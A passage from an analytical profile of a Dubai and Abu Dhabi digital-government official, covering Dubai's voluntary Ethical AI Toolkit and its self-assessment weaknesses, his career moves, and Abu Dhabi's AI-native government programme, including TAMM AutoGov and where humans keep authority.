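Lootah probably had little or no direct part in the toolkit. The launch announcement credits the Smart Dubai Office and quotes Bin Bishr and Younus Al Nasser, by then chief executive of the Dubai Data Establishment. Both also spoke for it in February 2020, when Smart Dubai said its data team was responsible for promoting ethical AI. Al Nasser was again the spokesman in Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Electricity and Water Authority (DEWA) Adopts Smart Dubai's Ethical AI Toolkit*.

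However, Song, who worked for Digital Dubai, credits the AI Lab with creating the toolkit. If so, some of Lootah's staff may have contributed through the Lab. But Song does not name Lootah, and none of the launch documents presents him as an author, sponsor or spokesman. On the available evidence, he headed a sister body. His recorded role in Smart Dubai's AI work was in launching Saad and in promoting the Lab in 2017.

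### The case against self-assessment

An organisation that uses the questionnaire assesses itself and faces no penalty for a bad result or a dishonest answer. Critics call it "ethics washing" when organisations adopt ethical language without changing what they do. *The Future of AI in the GCC Post-NPM Landscape* (Albous, Alboloushi and Lacheret, 2025), a comparison of Kuwait and the UAE, argues that ethics washing typically arises when codes without penalties replace law or independent oversight.

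Staff may also have a personal interest in a good mark. In interviews for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), industry professionals described pressure to assess systems so that they would pass, and said that bonuses often depended on goals such as compliance certification. The interviewees worked for companies, but a Dubai civil servant whose project is waiting for approval could easily feel the same pressure.

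In 2019, Bin Bishr defended the guidelines by arguing that AI was not yet mature enough for fixed rules, which could stifle innovation, but that organisations still needed guidance. Al Nasser hoped that governments would eventually use the guidelines as a blueprint for laws. In *AI ethics and Dubai*, Smart Dubai adviser Andrew Collinge did not entirely disagree with critics who found such principles too broad to be meaningful. He accepted that other policies might replace the toolkit within a few years, but still thought it was worth publishing because doing so showed that ethics mattered to the wider adoption of AI.

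These are reasonable arguments against writing a detailed AI law in 2019, but they don't explain why nobody checked the answers. A reviewer with access to the system could have done that without a new AI law. Dubai could also compel its own departments, as it had done with UAE PASS. Albous and his colleagues name concentrated authority and credible sanctions among the reasons the UAE turned AI pilots into working services.

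The best evidence that the questionnaire works comes from the RTA, which made it mandatory for all its own AI systems. The RTA applied it to 15 projects and found ethical gaps that had gone unnoticed, according to Smart Dubai. So self-assessment can help an organisation that wants to find its faults. DEWA, the utility, gave 13 of its own AI uses an average score of 89.95%, but without an outside check there is no way to tell whether that reflects careful work or lenient marking.

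Few organisations used the questionnaire in its first year. By February 2020 they had used it on 18 projects, 15 at the RTA and three at the Lab. Dubai Police and DEWA had also adopted it by the time Smart Dubai issued its *Ethical AI Toolkit request for information* (2020) to find new tools that would help developers fix the problems behind the red alerts.

The authority later moved closer to its critics' position. Digital Dubai's *An update on our next steps towards safe and fair AI* (2021) called audits and wider "assurance" (trustworthy evidence for outsiders about how a system performs) "integral" to the digital economy. The authority planned three trials but does not seem to have published any results.

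### The toolkit's status in 2026

The toolkit has probably survived as a voluntary resource. The questionnaire now carries Digital Dubai's name, so the authority kept it after the 2021 reorganisation. The UAE AI Office's *What is the self-assessment tool for?* introduces a nearly identical federal version that, like Dubai's, has no audits. The federal guidelines of December 2022 have eight principles and give detailed guidance on privacy, security and other matters that Dubai's questionnaire leaves out. There are no recent figures for how many organisations in Dubai still use the questionnaire.

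In 2022, Digital Dubai published a framework for synthetic data, artificial records that organisations can use in place of real people's information. The emirate opened the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence in June 2023 to speed up the government's use of AI. Gulf News' *How Dubai is using AI to transform public services*, written after the Centre opened, still lists the Lab with IBM among Digital Dubai's initiatives.

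Dubai announced its AI Policy for Government Entities in April 2025, alongside a report on more than 100 uses of AI, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews first edition of Dubai State of AI Report*. The policy covers responsible and ethical use of AI across all departments, with an emphasis on transparency and on systems that work together. It is unclear whether departments face a penalty for ignoring it. In April 2026, Digital Dubai followed it with the AI Integration Matrix Framework, a white paper on how departments can move from separate AI projects to connected ones.

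## Digital Dubai, Dubai Municipality and Abu Dhabi, 2021 to 2026

Digital Dubai took over the emirate's digital programme in June 2021. It combined four bodies: Lootah's Establishment, the Dubai Data Establishment, the Dubai Electronic Security Centre and the Dubai Statistics Centre. Its Director General was Hamad Al Mansoori, who had run the federal telecommunications regulator, Smart Dubai's partner on UAE PASS. The Establishment kept its name at first, and Lootah was still speaking as its chief executive that October.

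On 15 August 2022 Sheikh Hamdan promoted Matar Al Hemeiri, who ran the infrastructure side of the Establishment, to chief executive, according to Dubai Protocol's *Hamdan bin Mohammed issues Resolutions on appointments, promotions in DGHR* (2022). The resolution still called it the Smart Dubai Government Establishment. Gulf News (2022) also reported the promotion, and neither account mentions Lootah. He must have left between October 2021 and August 2022, probably nearer the end of that period unless Dubai left the job empty for months.

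In June 2023 Sheikh Hamdan named Al Hemeiri chief executive of the "Digital Dubai Government Establishment", according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed Issues Resolutions on Appointments and Promotions*. This second appointment was almost certainly to the same job under the organisation's new name, so it doesn't mean that Lootah stayed until 2023. The same resolutions appointed a single chief executive for data and statistics, which suggests that the authority's four bodies had become three.

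### Dubai Municipality and company boards

Lootah later became chief executive of the Corporate Support Services Sector at Dubai Municipality, according to his official biography in the Department of Government Enablement's *Our commitment*. The Municipality handles waste, sewerage, building permits, public health and parks. A corporate support division usually runs finance, staffing, purchasing and technology for the rest of an organisation. If this one did, Lootah moved from supplying shared systems to the whole government to managing the same functions inside one large part of it.

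The biography gives no dates for the post. It must have come after his time at the Establishment, because the SXSW biography from those years doesn't mention it, and it had ended by the spring of 2025, when he was in Abu Dhabi. In May 2024, Dubai Municipality (2024) published profiles of the chief executives of its planning sector and four agencies, but listed nobody for corporate support. Lootah may already have left, or the document may have been incomplete. By 2025 the corporate support sector had an acting chief executive, Sayed Ismail Al Hashimi, according to Economy Middle East. Lootah therefore most likely held the post from about 2022 to 2024, but an official notice of his appointment could easily change either date.

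His Abu Dhabi biography lists him as a current board member of Emirates Integrated Telecommunications, which trades as du, and the Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy. Zonebourse adds a directorship at Dubai Financial Market, the city's stock exchange, and the chairmanship of Al Islami Foods. It lists both as current, but it also lists him as still running the Smart Dubai Government Establishment, so it is an unreliable guide to which positions he still holds. He stood for the exchange's board in 2023, so he joined it that year or later unless he was seeking another term. He probably still holds the du and Digital Economy seats, but it is uncertain whether he holds the other two positions. Neither profile gives a start date for any of the four.

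### The move to Abu Dhabi

Abu Dhabi created DGE in September 2023 by merging several government entities. Ahmed Al Kuttab has chaired the department from the start. An author's note to his *Abu Dhabi is embracing dynamic population data. Here’s why* lists its duties as digitisation, data and AI, cybersecurity, staff development, procurement, the emirate's statistics and TAMM, its single app for government services. DGE's remit is wider than Digital Dubai's, since it also trains civil servants and sets the terms for government purchasing.

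Lootah probably joined as an adviser. His biography describes him as "responsible for serves as the Digital Government Advisor" for GovDigital, which looks like an unfinished edit to replace an old job with a new one. If so, he was an adviser before his promotion and doesn't hold both jobs now.

Abu Dhabi's Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet, promoted him to Director General of GovDigital. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's one-sentence announcement is undated, but it was on the office's list of news about the department, *Department of Government Enablement*, by June 2025. The list seems to run from newest to oldest, and the announcement is four places above the notice of Ibrahim Nassir's appointment as the department's undersecretary in March. That puts Lootah's appointment between March and June 2025, most likely in March or April.

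Lootah is one of five directors general at DGE. GovDigital supplies the systems that the emirate's government entities share, much as the Establishment did in Dubai. In Dubai he also ran the public app, DubaiNow, but TAMM has its own Director General, Mohamed Al Askar, who is mainly responsible for the app and its features. Lootah's systems support TAMM, and he often speaks about it in interviews.

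### The AI-native programme and its numbers

Abu Dhabi's digital strategy for 2025 to 2027 aims to create the world's first "AI-native" government, with AI built into the work of every public entity by the end of the period. The budget is 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion), according to the Fortune article *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (Rashid, 2026). In October 2025 the government announced a 19-megawatt data centre for its own use. That figure is the amount of power the site can draw, which roughly indicates its size but not how much of it is in use.

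Lootah gave the fullest account of the programme in an interview with Yovchev (2026), in *TAMM & AI in Government*, published on 2 October. More than 100 uses of AI were live in more than 40 government entities, he said, and more than 200 others were in development. Two of his examples:

- More than 10,000 physicians use AI during appointments to see a patient's information in structured form.
- Software watches more than 625 road cameras for incidents and hazards, with a reported detection time of three seconds per camera.

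These are substantial systems, but the totals are a poor measure of progress towards the goal. A hundred uses across 40 entities is two or three each, and a "use" could range from a tool for drafting letters to the system those physicians rely on. A camera system that spots one crash in three seconds could still miss many others, or mistake shadows on the road for crashes and send crews out. Yovchev also reports that Abu Dhabi trained 95% of its civil servants in AI, but that figure probably counts people who finished a course, which doesn't show what they can now do with AI.

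Lootah said TAMM offered more than 1,170 services to more than 4.5 million people and handled over 17 million transactions a year, or just under four per user. The emirate of Abu Dhabi had about 4.1 million residents in 2024, so the user count must include people who don't live there, such as visitors or former residents.

He also said that 96% of the transactions were completed "autonomously". Much of that may be ordinary automation rather than AI. An online payment for a parking permit, for example, needed no official even ten years ago. Even if the 96% figure is taken at face value, the other 4%, about 680,000 transactions a year, still require a person at some stage.

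Lootah considers the shared infrastructure more important than any of these counts. Government entities use common data systems and AI tools instead of each building their own. In November he told Rasheed (2026), in *Abu Dhabi to showcase more than 80 AI projects at GITEX 2026*, that an entity should not have to redevelop something that already works elsewhere. The argument for Dubai's shared ERP was the same, and it has the same weakness, because a fault in a common tool affects every entity that uses it.

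He told Yovchev that getting 40 entities to work as one was an organisational problem before it was a technical one, because each had its own data, processes and "institutional logic". His answer was common standards and systems. Political authority must have mattered at least as much. Stanciuc (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's AI-native government runs daily life*, argues that the model works only because an absolute monarchy can rebuild the state in a way no democracy could. Rashid more cautiously credits years of integration, money and the power to require entities to take part.

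A democracy can also pass a law that makes its departments share data, so Stanciuc's version goes too far. But a democracy usually has to win over a parliament, local councils and the courts first, and Abu Dhabi can skip most of that. Other governments will soon be able to test how well the system works elsewhere. In October 2026 Abu Dhabi launched TAMM Global, a private company that will offer the platform abroad, according to TradeArabia's *Abu Dhabi launches TAMM Global to take government AI platform worldwide* (2026). The launch also gives the emirate a commercial reason to present TAMM's results favourably.

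### A renewal through AutoGov

TAMM AutoGov, launched in October 2025, handles government tasks for residents who sign up, such as renewing licences, paying bills and booking routine health appointments. Lootah calls it "agentic", meaning that the software takes a series of actions towards a goal without waiting for an instruction at each step.

Suppose a resident's car registration expires at the end of March. She opens TAMM once beforehand, sets her preferences and authorises AutoGov to handle renewals. TAMM already has the expiry date. As it approaches, AutoGov checks whether she is eligible to renew, which for a car would probably mean looking for valid insurance and a passed inspection. Those records belong to different organisations, so AutoGov coordinates with them through the shared systems. It then completes the paperwork and pays the fee. If everything is in order, she does nothing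 more. Ruba Al Hassan, DGE's Director General for strategy, told Rashid that this was the idea: "I don't ever have to think about my car registration ever again."

This is a good use of automation. Renewing the registration of an insured car that has passed its inspection takes little judgement, and having an official review each renewal would only add delay.

Cases where something goes wrong are harder. The eligibility check might wrongly fail, for example, if an insurer hasn't updated its records. A resident at a counter would find out immediately and could show her policy, but one who has been encouraged to forget about the matter might find out from a police officer in April, unless AutoGov warns her in time and a person can correct the record.

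Stanciuc writes that TAMM pays a resident's parking fine, "sometimes before you ask". A registration fee is due in any case, but a driver might want to contest a fine, and that may be harder after paying it. A simple fix would be for AutoGov to ask for approval before paying any penalty, or to pay penalties only if the user has opted in.

### Where a human keeps authority

Lootah's main principle for governing AI is to decide explicitly, for each deployment, where the system supports a professional and where "the human retains full authority". He told Yovchev that this work would determine whether AI-native government lasted or was merely "a headline". According to Yovchev's summary of the interview, Lootah considers setting guardrails before deployment the most important decision for building public trust.

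This is a sound principle, and more useful than a general promise to keep humans in control. It makes somebody decide who is responsible for what in each system before staff get used to following the software. For example, a road-hazard detector might be allowed to send an alert on its own, while only an official could close the road. The principle also suits a programme of this size, because no government could have a person review 17 million transactions a year, so it has to choose which ones need review.

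The medical system is the most demanding case. Lootah says it gives physicians better information "without replacing clinical judgement". Al Hassan likewise told Rashid that diagnosis and treatment remained the doctor's job, because the doctor could add context. She described AI that flags a patient's risk of diabetes, heart failure or kidney disease before the doctor chooses a treatment, and said the system saved doctors time looking for information.

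Those two benefits conflict. A doctor who reads only the AI's summary to save time probably can't notice that it has left out an allergy, as she could if she read the whole file. She still has full authority over the treatment, but less information to base her decisions on. The number of physicians using the system doesn't show how often this happens in Abu Dhabi. To find out, somebody would have to compare the errors that doctors catch with and without the software.

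Lootah's principle settles whether the doctor or the machine decides, but not which patients' data the machine may use. Licensed health facilities in Abu Dhabi must join Malaffi, the emirate's health information exchange, unless they are exempt, and a facility that doesn't join can lose its licence at renewal. By August 2025 the exchange reported 3.5 billion clinical records from more than 3,000 facilities. Abu Dhabi's rules allow providers to share records through it without a patient's written consent.

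Rashid found it unclear what further permission AI needs to analyse those records. Patients can ask the provider who collected their data to limit sharing. It is also unclear whether they can refuse the AI analysis and still let their doctors see the records. If they can't, a patient who objects to automated risk scores must either accept them or have an emergency doctor treat her without her history. By contrast, AutoGov, which can renew a resident's car registration, is optional, according to Al Hassan.

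TAMM already shows how the government could give residents more say. When someone reports a broken streetlight by photo, the department responsible can't close the request until that person confirms the repair. A similar check on decisions that affect people more seriously would give residents some authority alongside the professionals in Lootah's scheme.

When asked why residents should be comfortable with the government acting for them, Al Hassan pointed to its record of finishing projects and handling emergencies such as the pandemic. Rashid cites a 2026 survey by the communications firm Edelman in which 86% of people in the UAE trusted their government to do the right thing, compared with 53% across 28 other countries. Some of that gap surely reflects services that work, but the UAE restricts criticism of its rulers, which makes people's answers harder to interpret. The survey also asked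 about government in general, and someone could trust the government to run hospitals while disliking what it does with hospital records.

Lootah also emphasises "sovereign" infrastructure, meaning systems and data that stay under Abu Dhabi's control. Outside companies still play a large part in the programme, including Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, which formed a partnership with the government in 2025. This control can protect residents' data from foreign governments and suppliers, but not from their own government, which is the focus of Rashid's questions about consent.

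### GITEX, December 2026

GITEX opened on 7 December 2026 at Dubai World Trade Centre, where Lootah had once been in charge of technology. Abu Dhabi brought more than 80 projects, including a customs system that picks out shipments for closer inspection and an AI platform for government purchasing. Al Kuttab wanted visitors to judge AI by how much time it saved them.

The day before, Lootah told the Abu Dhabi newspaper Al-Ittihad (الاتحاد, 2026) that the emirate's lead in AI came from more than a decade of continuous investment and a clear vision from its leadership. The decade must include general digital spending, because the AI milestones that Stanciuc lists are more recent. The UAE appointed its first AI minister in 2017, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence followed two years later. Lootah's praise of the leadership is standard for an Emirati official and isn't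 much evidence of his own views. He was more specific with Rasheed two weeks earlier, saying that the shared tools had taken the government beyond pilot projects and that the aim was a government that "takes care of procedures".

On a GITEX panel, Lootah's DGE colleague Saud Al Dhawyani described a "machine readable government" that writes its policies so that AI systems can interpret them (Pereira, 2026, *AI-native state*, Gulf News). He said that clearance to import coffee beans used to take days and now took minutes, with a human still making the decision.

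This is similar to the "rules as code" that Lootah's team built for business licences in Dubai, but an AI that interprets a policy has more room for error than a program that compares a restaurant's floor area with a fixed minimum. An official who clears a shipment in minutes may be making a real decision based on a well-prepared file, or may be approving whatever the system recommends. Publishing how often officials overrule the system would be one way to find out.

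Al Dhawyani said that Abu Dhabi built security, privacy and consent into every use of AI, and that human accountability "needs to be strengthened as well". He put TAMM at about 1,200 services and 5 million people, slightly above Lootah's October figures. The number of AI uses had barely changed by what he called the last GITEX before the 2027 target, with more than 100 live and about 200 in the pipeline.
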